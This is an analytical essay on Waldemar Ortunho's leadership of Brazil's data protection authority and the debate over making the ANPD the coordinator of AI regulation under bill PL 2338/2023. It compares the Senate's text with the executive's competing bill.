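# Waldemar Gonçalves Ortunho Júnior and the case for Brazil's data protection authority as AI regulator

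## Ortunho, the ANPD and the proposed system of AI oversight

Waldemar Gonçalves Ortunho Júnior, an electronic engineer and reserve colonel in the Brazilian army, headed Brazil's data protection regulator, the ANPD, from November 2020 to November 2026. The ANPD (the Autoridade, now Agência, Nacional de Proteção de Dados) interprets and enforces the LGPD, Brazil's 2018 general data protection law. During his term, Congress took up a bill to regulate artificial intelligence, PL 2338/2023. The bill would create a national system of AI oversight, the SIA, in which existing regulators would work under one coordinating authority. Ortunho publicly argued that this authority should be the ANPD. In December 2024 the Senate passed a text that gives the ANPD this role, but the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, has not yet voted on it.

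### From army telecommunications to the ANPD

Ortunho spent most of his career in telecommunications. According to *Waldemar Goncalves Ortunho Júnior*, a speaker biography from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), he trained at the army's officer academy and its engineering institute. In the army he worked on its private radio networks, ran its telecommunications centre and headed the telematics section in the army minister's office. By 2004 he was at the Ministry of Communications, where he coordinated the evaluation of broadcasting grants and belonged to the group that chose Brazil's digital television standard. He then held engineering and consulting jobs, and from January 2019 to November 2020 he was president of Telebras, the state telecommunications company. The biography lists no post in law or data protection before the ANPD.

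President Jair Bolsonaro appointed the ANPD's first board on 6 November 2020, with Ortunho as director-president, its chair. Three of the five directors had a military background, which drew criticism. Queiroz (2026), in *Coronel Ortunho se despede da ANPD com 78% dos processos sancionadores*, writes that Ortunho was controversial from his nomination, especially because military men sat on the first board of a body meant to protect fundamental rights and police the use of personal data.

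The objection has some force regardless of the individuals involved. The LGPD binds ministries as well as companies, so the ANPD must sometimes investigate the government itself, and a career officer has spent his working life in a chain of command that ends with the president. Until October 2022, the ANPD was also formally part of the Presidency. However, directors serve fixed terms, and the president cannot dismiss them at will. Ortunho remained in his post for almost four years after Bolsonaro's presidency ended.

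By September 2026, when Ortunho answered critics in the magazine VEJA, the dispute had shifted to complaints that the ANPD had acquired "superpowers" and was engaging in censorship (Motta, 2026, *Presidente da ANPD rebate ataques por ‘superpoderes’ e defende cerco às redes*). He attributed the censorship charge to people opposed to the agency's inspection work and described the ANPD as "an organ of the state". His answer defends the institution but leaves open whether officers should have been on its first board.

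Ortunho received a six-year term. Queiroz notes that this is longer than a director of a federal regulatory agency usually serves. The law gave the first five directors terms of two, three, four, five and six years so that their seats would fall vacant one at a time.

Iagê Zendron Miola has run the agency as interim director-president since Ortunho's departure. According to Queiroz (2026), in *ANPD abre ao mercado comando da área que investiga vazamentos de dados*, Miola signed an order in that capacity on 27 November. The permanent post was still open when the order appeared in the official gazette on 1 December.

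President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva chooses the successor, subject to the Senate's approval. The government has reason to hurry with regulatory appointments generally, because the Senate that takes office in February 2027 will have a right-wing majority. VEJA's *Reeleito, Lula poderá indicar nomes para todas as cadeiras de agências reguladoras* (2026) reports that the government wants to speed up its nominations before then. Couto (2026), in *Governo quer preencher 33 vagas em órgãos regulatórios*, reports a target of filling 33 vacancies across the regulatory bodies by 17 December, citing Senator Randolfe Rodrigues.

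### What the LGPD covers and what the ANPD can do

The LGPD (Law 13,709 of August 2018) governs the handling of personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person. It applies to companies and public bodies, on paper and online, with exemptions for purposes such as journalism, national defence and criminal investigation. An organisation needs one of ten legal grounds to use someone's data. These include consent, which is the most familiar, performing a contract, meeting a legal duty and protecting credit. People can ask to see the data an organisation holds about them, correct errors and, in some cases, demand deletion.

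One provision, Article 20, already applies to AI. It lets people request a review of any decision that a machine made alone and that affects their interests, including decisions that define their credit or professional profile. The law does not require a human to carry out the review, which limits the right's value.

The ANPD does this partly by issuing binding regulations, for example on reporting security incidents and transferring data abroad. It also publishes guides that explain how it reads the law, and it carries out inspections. In *Importância, planejamento, propostas e ações da Agência Nacional de Proteção de Dados*, a slide presentation from December 2025, Ortunho (2025) sets out a sequence that the agency calls responsive enforcement. Staff first monitor, collecting information about risks and bad practice. If they find a problem, they try guidance and corrective measures, in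 cooperation with the organisation concerned. The agency imposes sanctions if the organisation ignores the corrective orders or offends again.

The sanctions begin with a warning. The ANPD can also fine a company up to 2% of its group's revenue in Brazil, capped at R$50 million per violation. It can publicise the violation, order data to be blocked or deleted, suspend a database or a whole processing activity, and, as a last resort, prohibit the activity. Public bodies are exempt from the fines but not from most of the other sanctions. Because the cap applies to each violation, total fines can be well above it. Queiroz reports that in August 2026 the ANPD fined ByteDance Brasil, the company behind TikTok, R$153.7 million over its handling of children's and adolescents' data, and ordered it to delete the data it had collected irregularly.

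These powers are substantial, but they cover only AI systems that use personal data, which make up a large share of the systems people worry about. A model that helps control a city's water supply may involve no personal data, and in that case the ANPD has nothing to enforce under the LGPD.

### What the AI bill sets out to do

PL 2338/2023 would fill that gap with a law specifically on AI. Senator Rodrigo Pacheco's original bill, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (Pacheco, 2023), proposed national rules for the development, deployment and responsible use of AI, to protect fundamental rights and ensure safe and reliable systems. The Senate approved a reworked version on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber on 17 March 2025, according to the Senado Federal's official record, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023). Congress then postponed the Chamber's vote until after the October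 2026 elections, as Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported in July.

The bill's workings are easiest to follow in the consolidated draft that the Senado Federal published. Senator Eduardo Gomes presented it in early December 2024, days before the vote, as the bill's rapporteur, the legislator who redrafts a bill and recommends how colleagues should vote on it. Article numbers and some details may differ in the version now before the Chamber, which can also amend the bill.

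The draft sorts AI systems by how much harm they could do. At the top are uses of "excessive risk", which it bans outright. These include:

- systems meant to induce people to behave in ways that harm health, safety or fundamental rights
- systems that assess someone's personality or past behaviour to predict whether they will commit a crime
- systems that facilitate the creation of child sexual abuse material
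- illegitimate or disproportionate scoring of citizens by the state to decide their access to services
- autonomous weapons
- real-time biometric identification at a distance in public places, such as live facial recognition

The last ban has wide exceptions. Police could still use live identification to look for missing people, recapture fugitives, carry out arrest warrants, and catch someone in the act of a crime that carries more than two years in prison. With a judge's authorisation, they could also use it in some criminal investigations.

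The proposed system also lists twelve high-risk uses, a tier below the banned ones. These include safety devices in critical infrastructure such as the water supply, university admissions, recruitment and the management of workers, medical diagnosis, autonomous vehicles, border control, decisions about access to essential public or private services, and several police and court applications. A system is not considered high-risk if it does only a narrow procedural task or has no influence on the outcome.

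Most of the bill's obligations apply to high-risk systems. Developers and the organisations that deploy these systems would have to keep documentation, test for reliability and take steps against discriminatory bias. Before a system goes on the market, they would also need a written algorithmic impact assessment covering its risks and benefits for fundamental rights and the measures that reduce the risks. The assessment's conclusions would be public, apart from trade secrets. People affected by a high-risk system could demand an explanation, contest the result and ask for a human to review it. These rights go further than article 20 of the LGPD, although the draft makes human review depend on the context, the risk and the state of the technology.

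For everything else, the duties are light. People have the right to know that they are dealing with an AI system, and rights to privacy and freedom from unlawful discrimination. In most cases the draft does not require an organisation to assess its system's risk level in advance, but doing so counts in its favour if it later faces a penalty. Developers of general-purpose and generative models must make that assessment. If a model poses "systemic risk", they must also document their tests and the risks they could not remove, and publish a summary of the training data.

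The draft uses the LGPD's penalty figures of R$50 million per violation and 2% of revenue, and adds the power to suspend an AI system temporarily or permanently.

### How the SIA would divide the work

The proposed law would affect banks, hospitals, airlines and schools, and its drafters had to decide who would enforce it. According to *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*, an analysis by the Brazilian research organisation Data Privacy Brasil, the Senate dropped the idea of one central authority in favour of a system built on existing regulators, such as Anatel (telecommunications), Anvisa (health products), Anac (civil aviation) and the Central Bank. In proposals it sent to the Senate in May 2024, the ANPD (2024) called this arrangement hybrid regulation, in which sector regulators keep their own powers while one authority coordinates them. The text that the Senate passed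 gives the coordinating role to the ANPD, as Congresso em Foco's *Senado aprova regulamentação das IAs; texto segue para a Câmara* reported.

In the Senado Federal draft, the SIA also includes a council for cooperation among regulators and with civil society, and a committee of scientists and other experts. Both are mainly advisory. The ANPD and the sector regulators hold the power, and how they divide it depends on whether an industry has its own regulator.

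If a bank used a model to score loan applicants, for example, the Central Bank would write the specific rules as the bank's sector regulator, assuming that the government lists it as a member of the SIA. It would first have to decide whether the model is high-risk. The draft's list does not include credit scoring, but it does include systems that assess eligibility for essential private services, so the answer depends on whether a loan is an essential service, and perhaps on the kind of loan. If the Central Bank decided that the model was high-risk, it would receive the impact assessment, inspect the bank, take reports of serious incidents and punish violations.

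Together with the other members of the SIA, the ANPD would issue binding general rules on how to prepare an impact assessment and report an incident, so that a bank and a hospital would follow the same basic method. It would publish a single national list of high-risk systems, compiled from the sector regulators' lists, and keep a public database of impact assessments. It could also audit the scoring model, or investigate it jointly with the Central Bank. But the ANPD would struggle to overrule the Central Bank on a technical question about credit models, because the draft gives sector regulators precedence on the technical and specific aspects of AI in their own markets. The bank would still answer to the ANPD under the LGPD for the personal data that goes into the model.

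Suppose a chain of furniture shops buys software to rank job applications. The high-risk list names recruitment and the screening of candidates, so the software would almost certainly count as high-risk unless it only did something trivial, such as converting CVs into a common format. Because no federal agency regulates furniture retail, the ANPD would have residual competence, which is the full power to regulate, inspect and punish where an economic activity has no specific regulator. It would write both the general and the detailed rules for the hiring tool, inspect the company, and presumably receive the impact assessment too. It would have little to do as coordinating authority, since there would be no second regulator to coordinate with, but it would have to work with the Ministry of Labour on general guidelines for protecting workers from the effects of AI.

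So the ANPD would have much more to do in the furniture shop than in the bank, but the line between the two cases is blurry. If the bank bought the same software to rank its own job applicants, it would be unclear whether the ANPD's residual competence applied. Banking has its own regulator, but the draft limits each sector regulator to its existing legal remit, and it is far from obvious that the Central Bank's remit covers how banks recruit staff. Under the draft, the ANPD would negotiate agreements with the other members of the SIA on who handles such overlaps and gaps.

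## What Ortunho and the ANPD argued

Ortunho made his most direct claim to the AI role on 17 October 2023, at a Senate infrastructure committee hearing on the ANPD's general work. AI took up only a few sentences of his talk. According to the transcript, the Senado Federal's *40ª* (2023), he said that anything involving personal data was the ANPD's responsibility, whatever the technology. He went further and called the ANPD a "natural authority" to take on AI. The LGPD already gave it related duties, such as those on automated decisions. He warned that if Brazil set up another authority with a lot of overlap, the two could clash.

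Nobody at the hearing asked who should regulate AI. Twenty-one senators had signed in, but the chair, Confúcio Moura, explained that other meetings had kept them away. Moura asked all the questions himself, some on behalf of the public.

Seven months later, on 21 May 2024, Ortunho described a more modest role for the ANPD at a seminar on personal data and AI organised by Brazil's delegation to the Mercosur parliament. By then, Senator Gomes had presented a new text of the bill, which included the SIA, headed by a coordinating authority. According to the seminar's transcript, the Senado Federal's *2ª* (2024), Ortunho said the report on the bill had indicated the ANPD as the centralising body, "but not the only agency" that would deal with AI. He wanted a central body to work with all the sector agencies in a forum that drew on each one's expertise. His account went slightly further than the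 text, which left the choice of authority to the government. Senator Carlos Viana, who chaired the Senate's temporary committee on AI (the CTIA), had told the same audience that the ANPD was the suggested choice.

These positions are compatible if Ortunho objected only to creating a new authority, not to sharing the work with existing ones. But a forum in which the ANPD, the Central Bank and Anatel all regulate AI also involves plenty of overlap. If a forum can manage that overlap, it could presumably manage overlap with a new AI authority.

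Ortunho himself described a case of successful overlap at the October hearing. When Facebook and WhatsApp announced in 2021 that they would share data, the ANPD invited the consumer protection secretariat, the federal prosecutors and the competition authority to join its inquiry. Facebook changed its platform internationally to meet one of Brazil's transparency demands, and each of the four bodies then pursued its own part of the case. A defender of Ortunho could reply that those bodies enforce quite different laws, whereas an AI authority would enforce rules much like the LGPD's. The warning about conflict therefore depends on the claim that the two sets of rules govern the same matters.

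### The arguments for the ANPD

Ortunho's broadest argument starts from the fact that every public body and every company holds personal data. He said in May 2024 that the ANPD therefore already works across the whole economy, and that adding AI would be "natural".

The premise is true, and the experience it describes is relevant. Few Brazilian regulators deal with banks, hospitals and ministries under a single law. However, the ANPD's authority over these organisations covers only personal data. It can investigate how a hospital stores patient records, but that doesn't equip its staff to judge whether a diagnostic model misreads scans. At the same seminar, Senator Marcos Pontes pointed out that AI uses every kind of data. Estela Aranha, a member of the UN's advisory body on AI, described American farmers who could not switch AI suppliers because the first one kept the data from their farms.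 Such a dispute need not involve personal data.

The same premise can also support the opposite conclusion. In October 2023 Ortunho had used it to explain that the ANPD was overstretched because even the corner shop holds personal data and he had only a handful of people to enforce the law.

His second argument was that the LGPD already regulates AI through Article 20. The article gives people the right to a review of fully automated decisions and requires organisations to explain, on request, the criteria and procedures behind them. If an organisation withholds the explanation as a trade secret, the ANPD can audit the system for discrimination.

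In May 2024 Ortunho described automated decisions as those that use AI, and said that people have a right to know why a system approved or blocked them, for example in a financial transaction. But automated decisions and uses of AI only partly overlap. A simple rule that rejects every loan applicant below a certain income makes automated decisions without AI. A doctor who makes a diagnosis after reading a model's suggestion is using AI, but the decision is not solely automated. And a model that generates fake videos of a candidate may not decide anything about anyone.

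Article 20 does give the ANPD a real basis for regulating AI in credit and recruitment, where some of the most consequential systems operate, but the agency had not yet done much with it. AI was item 7 on its regulatory agenda for 2025 and 2026, and a technical note by the ANPD (2025) shows that staff were still compiling the public's contributions to the planned regulation.

Ortunho also argued that a new technology does not justify a new authority. As early as August 2023, at a Senate hearing to mark five years of the LGPD, he said that creating an authority for each new technology or business model would produce conflict, and that the ANPD still felt "in the flesh" what it meant to start from zero (Senado Federal, *3ª*, 2023). He had good grounds for the second point, since the ANPD got its first board more than two years after the LGPD became law.

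This seems to me his best argument against a new body, but it does little to show which existing body should have the job. Anatel could make the same argument. The ANPD's own history also partly undercuts it, because Brazil created the agency to handle a subject that cuts across every sector when it could have divided the work among older agencies. Ortunho also needed to argue that the ANPD in particular had relevant expertise. He did so cautiously in August 2023, saying that the agency's knowledge of data protection made it a candidate for new duties.

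Finally, Ortunho conceded that the role would require more staff, more money and a stronger structure, but said this would be true of any agency and so was no reason to create a new one. That is a fair answer to proposals for a new authority, which would have to hire all its staff, but a weaker one to proposals for using an established regulator. Some agencies have more capacity than others, and one that already struggles with its existing work would need more additional resources.

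### Miriam Wimmer's version

Ortunho's fellow director Miriam Wimmer explained more fully how the arrangement would work. She had sat on the commission of jurists that drafted the original bill, and she addressed the CTIA on 24 October 2023, a week after Ortunho's testimony. She thought it was a mistake to treat centralised and decentralised regulation as opposites, according to the hearing transcript, the Senado Federal's *9ª* (2023). She proposed much the same arrangement for AI as under the LGPD, where sector regulators keep their powers while the ANPD has the final word within the administration on what the law means and applies the law's sanctions.

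In her scheme, the government would set policy, including the national AI strategy, and a central regulator would interpret and implement the law. Sector regulators would meet in a permanent forum, and an advisory council would represent society. The central regulator would give companies and citizens one source of guidance and reduce the risk that two agencies interpret the same rule differently.

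Wimmer was more cautious than Ortunho about the ANPD's role. She told the senators that the ANPD saw itself as capable of taking this cross-sector view, but that any wider role depended on strengthening the agency and giving it the independence of a regulatory agency. She also admitted that, although both the LGPD and the AI bill require organisations to report security incidents, the parallel with data protection was incomplete because an AI incident need not concern individuals.

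Her proposals came from an ANPD technical note dated 17 October, the day Ortunho spoke. Mondaq's *ANPD's compiled technical notes in 2023* summarises the note as arguing that the ANPD is the "ideal central authority". In July 2024 Wimmer repeated the claim in milder terms, telling journalists that the ANPD could be the body responsible for overseeing AI because the subject is so close to data protection, Congresso em Foco reported. She was explaining an order the agency had issued against Meta that day, which suspended a privacy policy that let the company train generative AI on its users' information.

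### The 2023 study of the bill

Machado, Anjos and colleagues (2023) give the most detailed defence of the claim that the two laws cover the same subjects. Their study, *Análise preliminar pela Autoridade Nacional de Proteção de Dados (ANPD)*, sets out the agency's position on the original bill and compares the bill with the LGPD on individual rights, high-risk systems and governance. The ANPD released it in July 2023, and a law journal reprinted it later that year.

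They found that the bill's right to contest AI outputs conflicted with Article 20. The bill let people contest an output only if it had relevant legal effects or a significant impact on their interests, while Article 20 requires only that a decision affect someone's interests. Because the bill didn't mention Article 20, they warned, it was unclear which test applied when an AI system used personal data. The criticism is a good one, although the bill was also broader than Article 20 in that it covered recommendations and predictions and did not require that a machine make the decision alone.

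Machado and colleagues observe that many high-risk systems process personal data because they make decisions about people in areas such as credit, employment, public security and health. They give the example of a recruiting tool that Amazon abandoned after it marked down women's CVs. They also argue that finding discrimination necessarily involves assessing risks from sensitive personal data, which is within the ANPD's remit. That claim is too broad, because the bill's definition of discrimination includes age, gender and socioeconomic class, none of which is on the LGPD's list of sensitive data.

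The governance comparison is more convincing. The bill's algorithmic impact assessment closely resembles the LGPD's existing data protection impact report, and a company that uses facial recognition would have to prepare both. If separate authorities designed the two without coordinating, the company would probably do much of the work twice.

The study concludes that the ANPD is a "key authority" for AI. It also says that whichever body supervises AI should align its work with the ANPD's. The overlaps it found support that requirement well, but they don't establish that the ANPD itself has to be the supervisor.

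### The powers the ANPD asked for

By May 2024 the ANPD was making the stronger claim that it was the most suitable body to lead AI regulation. In *PL 2338* (2024), its written amendments to Gomes's text, it based this claim on its technical expertise and its mandate to protect a constitutional right. It supported hybrid regulation because AI crosses sector boundaries, so someone has to harmonise the rules.

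The amendments focus on the powers the coordinating authority would have, whichever body it was. They do not propose naming the ANPD in the law.

| Article | Gomes's text of April 2024 | What the ANPD asked for |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The authority has technical, decision-making and financial autonomy | Freedom from hierarchical control, and fixed terms for its leaders |
| 15 | The SIA regulates high-risk systems, and sector regulators handle the technical details in their markets | The authority issues the rules and lists of high-risk uses, in collaboration with the rest of the SIA |
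| 21 | No specific power over biometric systems | The authority can add rules on their use, in collaboration with the rest of the SIA |
| 41 | The authority has full powers where no sector regulator exists | It regulates the whole law after hearing sector regulators, it alone applies the law's sanctions, and its powers over AI prevail over those of other bodies |
| 43 | No clause on final interpretation | It has the last word within the administration on the law's meaning, its own powers and any gaps |
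| 45 | Fines, suspensions and other sanctions | Daily fines as well, and a duty to hear sector regulators before applying the heavier sanctions |
| 69 | The government designates the authority, with no deadline | A deadline of 180 days |

The changes to Articles 41 and 43 matter most. In the earlier example of a bank that scores loan applicants, the Central Bank would have had a right to be heard, but the ANPD, if the government chose it as the AI regulator, would have had the final say on what the law meant and punished the bank. The ANPD maintained that its clause on sanctions only reinforced what Article 45 already provided, but the clause that made the authority's powers prevail over those of all other bodies went beyond Article 45.

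The ANPD's amendment to Article 41 also removed residual competence. The agency argued that regulators would struggle to tell where the authority's "full" competence ended and a partial one began. The bank that uses AI to hire staff presents this difficulty. The ANPD proposed giving the authority general power over every sector, with a duty to consult. This would have made the rules clearer, and the agency argued that it would stop citizens' rights from changing completely between one sector and the next. But it would also have settled most disputes over jurisdiction in the authority's favour.

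Some of the amendments would have restrained the authority. Under Article 44, it would have had to hold public hearings and analyse the likely impact of its rules before issuing them. There is also a sound reason for demanding independence under Article 4, since the authority would regulate the government's own use of AI.

Still, "hybrid" is a generous name for this design, because the authority would have had most of the power, with sector regulators having a voice. When Ortunho described the forum of agencies at a seminar two weeks later, he left out the authority's exclusive power to impose sanctions and its prevailing competence. This made the partnership sound more equal than the one his agency had requested in writing.

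### The risks Ortunho named

Ortunho wanted to lead AI regulation but said little about what could go wrong with AI. Discrimination was the only specific AI risk he named in May 2024, although his remarks on Article 20 imply that he was also concerned about unexplained decisions. In October 2023 he had mentioned facial recognition in football stadiums as an example of the use of sensitive data. He said more about the benefits of AI and called it "unthinkable" to retreat from the technology.

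Ortunho did not discuss physical accidents, election manipulation or weapons. Aranha, who spoke after him at the seminar, listed biological threats, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons among the dangers. The ANPD's written work was broader than Ortunho's speeches. Under its version of Article 15, regulators were to consider threats to cybersecurity and elections when they classified a system. The ANPD also dropped a criterion about how easily a system could identify people, arguing that this alone did not indicate a high impact on rights. The 2023 study had cited that criterion as evidence of the link between AI risk and personal data.

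These were short speeches to general audiences, so I would not infer too much from the omissions. But the risks he chose are the ones a data protection regulator knows best, and they make the ANPD look like a more obvious choice than a fuller list would.

### After the Senate vote

Ortunho emphasized AI less in his later statements. His December 2025 slides presented the same responsive enforcement he had described to senators in October 2023. AI companies could presumably have expected similar treatment.

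On 10 August 2026, Ortunho spoke at a Senate session for the first National Data Protection Day. In the transcript, the Senado Federal's *108ª Sessão Especial* (2026), he lists the agency's new duties under a law protecting children online, the rules implementing Brazil's internet law and a decree on protecting women online. He mentions neither AI nor the SIA, though other speakers brought up AI. The lawyer Fabricio da Mota Alves, who chaired Anatel's advisory council, placed AI governance on the ANPD's "near horizon" and said its next directors would need expertise in it.

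Ortunho had five minutes at a commemorative event, so his silence is poor evidence that he had changed his mind. He also had less reason to lobby senators, who had already voted to give the ANPD the role. And the ANPD had become a regulatory agency, a status he had told Moura in 2023 that it lacked and would benefit from. He now said that its staff, structure and budget were becoming more proportionate to its missions, but he meant the missions it had received since September 2025, which did not include coordinating the SIA.

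## How the bill's texts, other agencies and legislators answered

The Senate named the ANPD coordinator but did not give it the exclusive power to punish or the precedence over other regulators that the agency had asked for in May 2024. In December 2025, a year after the Senate's vote, the executive sent Congress a different version of the SIA that puts a council of ministers above the ANPD.

### How the ANPD came to be named

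Pacheco's original 2023 bill required the executive to designate a competent authority but did not name the agency. The authority would issue rules, carry out inspections, impose penalties and run a permanent forum with the sector regulators.

Senator Marcos Pontes, a former astronaut and science minister who was vice-chair of the CTIA, at first had a looser arrangement in mind. When he opened the committee's hearing on regulatory models in October 2023, he suggested that each agency deal with AI in its own field, while a central body, perhaps a council, would gather the information and make decisions on protection (transcript, Senado Federal, *Notas Taquigráficas*, 2023).

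By the Mercosur seminar of May 2024, Pontes had settled on the ANPD as the AI regulator. He said the committee had immediately ruled out a special AI agency, because a country that creates an agency for one technology will end up with agencies for 4K and 8K television. He thought the ANPD had the tools to coordinate the system, as long as it got a better budget and more staff (Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2024)). Ortunho made much the same argument against a new body, but he treated money and staff as something any agency would need, while Pontes made them a condition of his support.

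Senator Carlos Viana, the CTIA's chair, also supported the ANPD as AI regulator. He wanted it "improved and expanded", and working alongside Anatel, Anvisa, the Central Bank, the competition authority Cade and the health insurance regulator ANS. Viana did not advocate strict regulation, and said the original text, written by a commission of jurists, would have sent Brazilian AI back to the time of the Neanderthals. His support suggests that senators who wanted a lighter law did not see the ANPD as a threat to it.

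The April 2024 draft had left the choice of regulator to the executive. In June the rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, named the ANPD in the text, and the Senate kept that change. This gave the agency more security than a presidential decree would have, since a later government can replace a decree without Congress's approval.

### What the Senate's text lets the ANPD do

The law professor Juliana Bonacorsi de Palma examined the Senate's text for Data Privacy Brasil in *Opinião legal sobre a coordenação regulatória no PL 2.338* (Palma, 2025). She approves of the text's division between general and specific rules, with no hierarchy between the ANPD and the sector regulators. She argues that no single agency could know enough to regulate dam monitoring, clinical tests and motorway traffic, and that a "super agency" would also be at considerable risk of capture by the industries it regulates.

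But she found a serious ambiguity. The text repeatedly requires the ANPD to act "in collaboration" with the rest of the SIA but doesn't specify what happens if they disagree. Under Article 12, for example, the ANPD can change an AI system's risk classification or order an impact assessment, in collaboration with the sector regulators. On Palma's reading, if the ANPD wanted to classify a bank's credit model as high-risk and the Central Bank objected, the Central Bank could offer an opinion, but the ANPD alone would decide.

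Palma presents this as her own interpretation and recommends that the bill define "collaboration". Without a definition, the bank could argue in court that the decision was invalid because the Central Bank had not consented. If she is right, the ANPD would have more power over sector regulators than the text's language about harmony suggests, though still much less than it requested.

Where the text instead requires the ANPD and the sector regulators to act jointly, as in drawing up guidelines on AI's effects on workers, Palma concludes that they must all agree.

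### The executive's own bill

President Lula sent Congress a separate bill on the SIA on 8 December 2025, as Message 1,845. Marques Junior (2025), a director of the Institute of Brazilian Lawyers, asked the institute's AI commission to assess the bill and attached its text to the request. He noted that the bill would change what PL 2338/2023 provided.

The ministers who proposed the bill gave only a general reason in their covering memo, which was that the executive should take the initiative in deciding how to organise itself for the work that AI regulation would bring. They named no defect in the Senate's text, but it probably has a constitutional one. Only the president can introduce bills that create bodies in the federal administration, and the Supreme Court has often applied the same rule to bills that give those bodies new duties. Because PL 2338/2023 began in the Senate, a company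 that the ANPD fined could argue that the agency had never validly received the power to fine it. A bill from the president would weaken that argument.

The drafters evidently expected the Chamber to combine the two bills. Theirs refers to obligations "in this Law" but contains hardly any for companies.

The government also redesigned the system, placing a new body, the Brazilian Council for Artificial Intelligence (CBIA), at the top. The council is made up of the heads of up to five ministries and the head of the ANPD.

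| Matter | Text the Senate passed | Executive's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Overall direction | The ANPD coordinates the SIA, with no council of ministers | The CBIA approves guidelines for regulation, which the ANPD and sector regulators carry out |
| Binding general rules | The ANPD, "in collaboration" with the rest of the SIA | The ANPD, after comments that do not bind it |
| Changing a system's risk classification | The ANPD, "in collaboration" with sector regulators | The sector regulator, or the ANPD where there is none |
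| Standing committees | A council for cooperation among regulators, and a committee of experts | A committee of civil society and business, and a committee of experts |
| Residual competence | Economic activities with no sector regulator | Economic and social activities with no sector regulator |

This version resolves the ambiguity that Palma identified. When the ANPD writes general rules, the other members can comment on them but cannot block them. In individual cases, the sector regulator is in charge, so the Central Bank would decide whether the credit model was high-risk and whether to order an audit. The ANPD could take part in a joint investigation if there was good reason to suspect a violation.

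The ANPD would therefore lose power to both ministers and sector regulators. Unlike Anatel and the Central Bank, it would gain a seat on the CBIA. But the bill has no clear place for the forum of regulators that Ortunho had described to the Mercosur seminar. The ANPD would have to rely on agreements with the other members and on the CBIA's guidelines for coordinating them.

The CBIA also creates a problem for the ANPD's independence. Under the same bill, the ANPD would monitor whether federal bodies are transparent about their high-risk AI systems, and could question any public body about the data it used to train one. But ministers, whose own departments use AI, would approve the guidelines the ANPD has to follow, and the ANPD's head would hold one of up to six seats on the council. The bill leaves the choice of ministries to a later regulation and does not say how the council would vote.

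The democratic case for such a council is that elected governments should set national policy on AI. Miriam Wimmer proposed in 2023 that the executive do so while a regulator interpreted the law. But the CBIA's remit includes guidelines for regulation itself as well as policy on research, industry and jobs. Limiting the council to such policy would preserve most of the democratic benefit with much less risk to the ANPD's independence.

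### Anatel and the opponents of a central authority

Anatel was the only sector regulator on the panel at the October 2023 hearing. Its executive superintendent, Abraão Balbino e Silva, spoke on behalf of its president, Carlos Baigorri. He did not ask for the coordinating role in his opening statement. He mainly argued that existing public bodies had the powers to deal with dangers such as deepfakes in elections, and that Brazil could not in one year build a new body capable of doing it all.

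He did, however, describe a good regulator in terms that suited Anatel. He said a regulator needed autonomy, time, institutional strength and technically capable staff. Anatel had 25 years of experience, he said, and had started with landlines and payphones before learning to regulate mobile phones, broadband and satellites. He also mentioned chairing the group behind a United Nations resolution on AI. He wanted the law to set principles and transparency rules before it assigned responsibilities from the top down.

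This is a reasonable argument against a new agency, and it also counts somewhat against the ANPD, which was not yet three years old at the time. But Anatel's long experience with telephone companies is little evidence that it could recognise discrimination in a hiring tool, a subject on which the ANPD had more relevant knowledge.

Rodrigo da Silva Ferreira, the data protection officer of Brazil's state mint, opposed any central AI authority, even one that only coordinated. He gave the example of a self-driving car, which can crash because of a faulty sensor, an ordinary control program or a machine-learning model. He argued that it makes more sense for one regulator to look at the whole car than for an AI authority to look at one component.

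That is a strong argument for letting sector regulators lead in their own markets, which both versions of the SIA do, but a weaker one against having a coordinator. Ferreira worried about overlap, since one company may build a model, a second may put it in a product and a third may adapt the product, and each may answer to a different regulator. But this overlap would exist without a coordinator too, and someone would still have to decide which regulator handles what.

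Ferreira argued that the government should handle coordination, because it is political work and regulators lack the democratic legitimacy for it. Two years later, the executive's bill gave part of that work to ministers but still left the ANPD to write the general rules.

He also pointed to a conflict within the ANPD's own field. Models are often less accurate for groups that are poorly represented in their training data, and correcting this may require more data on sensitive characteristics such as race, which the LGPD restricts. He wanted Congress to add a legal ground for using such data to counter discrimination. If the ANPD led AI regulation, it could give companies a single answer on how to reconcile the LGPD with the AI law. But it might favour restricting the data, the side of the problem it knows best, and it could not create the new legal ground itself.

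Business representatives shared some of Ferreira's concerns. Hélio Moraes of the Brazil–Canada Chamber of Commerce feared that a central authority would apply one standard to health, insurance and finance, and that its powers would overlap with those of other agencies. He said some authorities in Brazil were already claiming powers over AI. He still accepted an authority with general powers over cross-cutting questions, provided that its members came from many disciplines and that sector agencies did the detailed risk assessments. The Senate passed something fairly close to this, except that the ANPD's board has five members and the text relies on advisory bodies for other expertise.

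### Personal data and residual competence

Dora Kaufman, who studies AI at the Pontifical Catholic University of São Paulo, objects that most uses of AI involve no personal data. If so, a data protection agency has little experience with most of what it would coordinate.

The objection is right about the technology as a whole, but it weakens the ANPD's case less than it seems to. Most of the bill's duties fall on high-risk systems, and many of these make decisions about people, as the ANPD noted in its 2023 study. Where personal data matters least, as in a model that monitors a dam, there is usually a sector regulator with engineers who understand the subject. The ANPD would still write general rules for those systems, such as how to report an accident, and its inexperience could show in those rules.

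Residual competence creates harder cases. No federal agency regulates the development of AI models as an economic activity, so a company that builds a general-purpose model would probably fall under the ANPD. If the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack without revealing anyone's personal data, the ANPD would be the lead regulator for a risk far from its expertise, with no sector regulator to rely on.

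The executive's bill could make this more confusing. It lets both sector regulators and the ANPD designate general-purpose models as of "material relevance", each within its own remit. Banks, telephone companies and shops may all use the same model, so several agencies could claim an interest in it. The bill provides for agreements between the ANPD and other members of the SIA, but has no rule for who decides if they cannot reach one.

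Palma defends the idea of residual competence. She argues that if AI were unregulated in sectors without a regulator, governments could free an industry from the AI law by abolishing its regulator. She would keep the function but drop the term "residual regulator", which has no established meaning in Brazilian public law and could cause disputes over interpretation.

Palma worries most about the workload, since the ANPD's residual competence would extend even to industries that do not exist yet. These activities could go unregulated in practice even though the law covers them. Her warning carries more weight than an opponent's would, because her task was to improve the bill's system of coordination and she generally approves of it.

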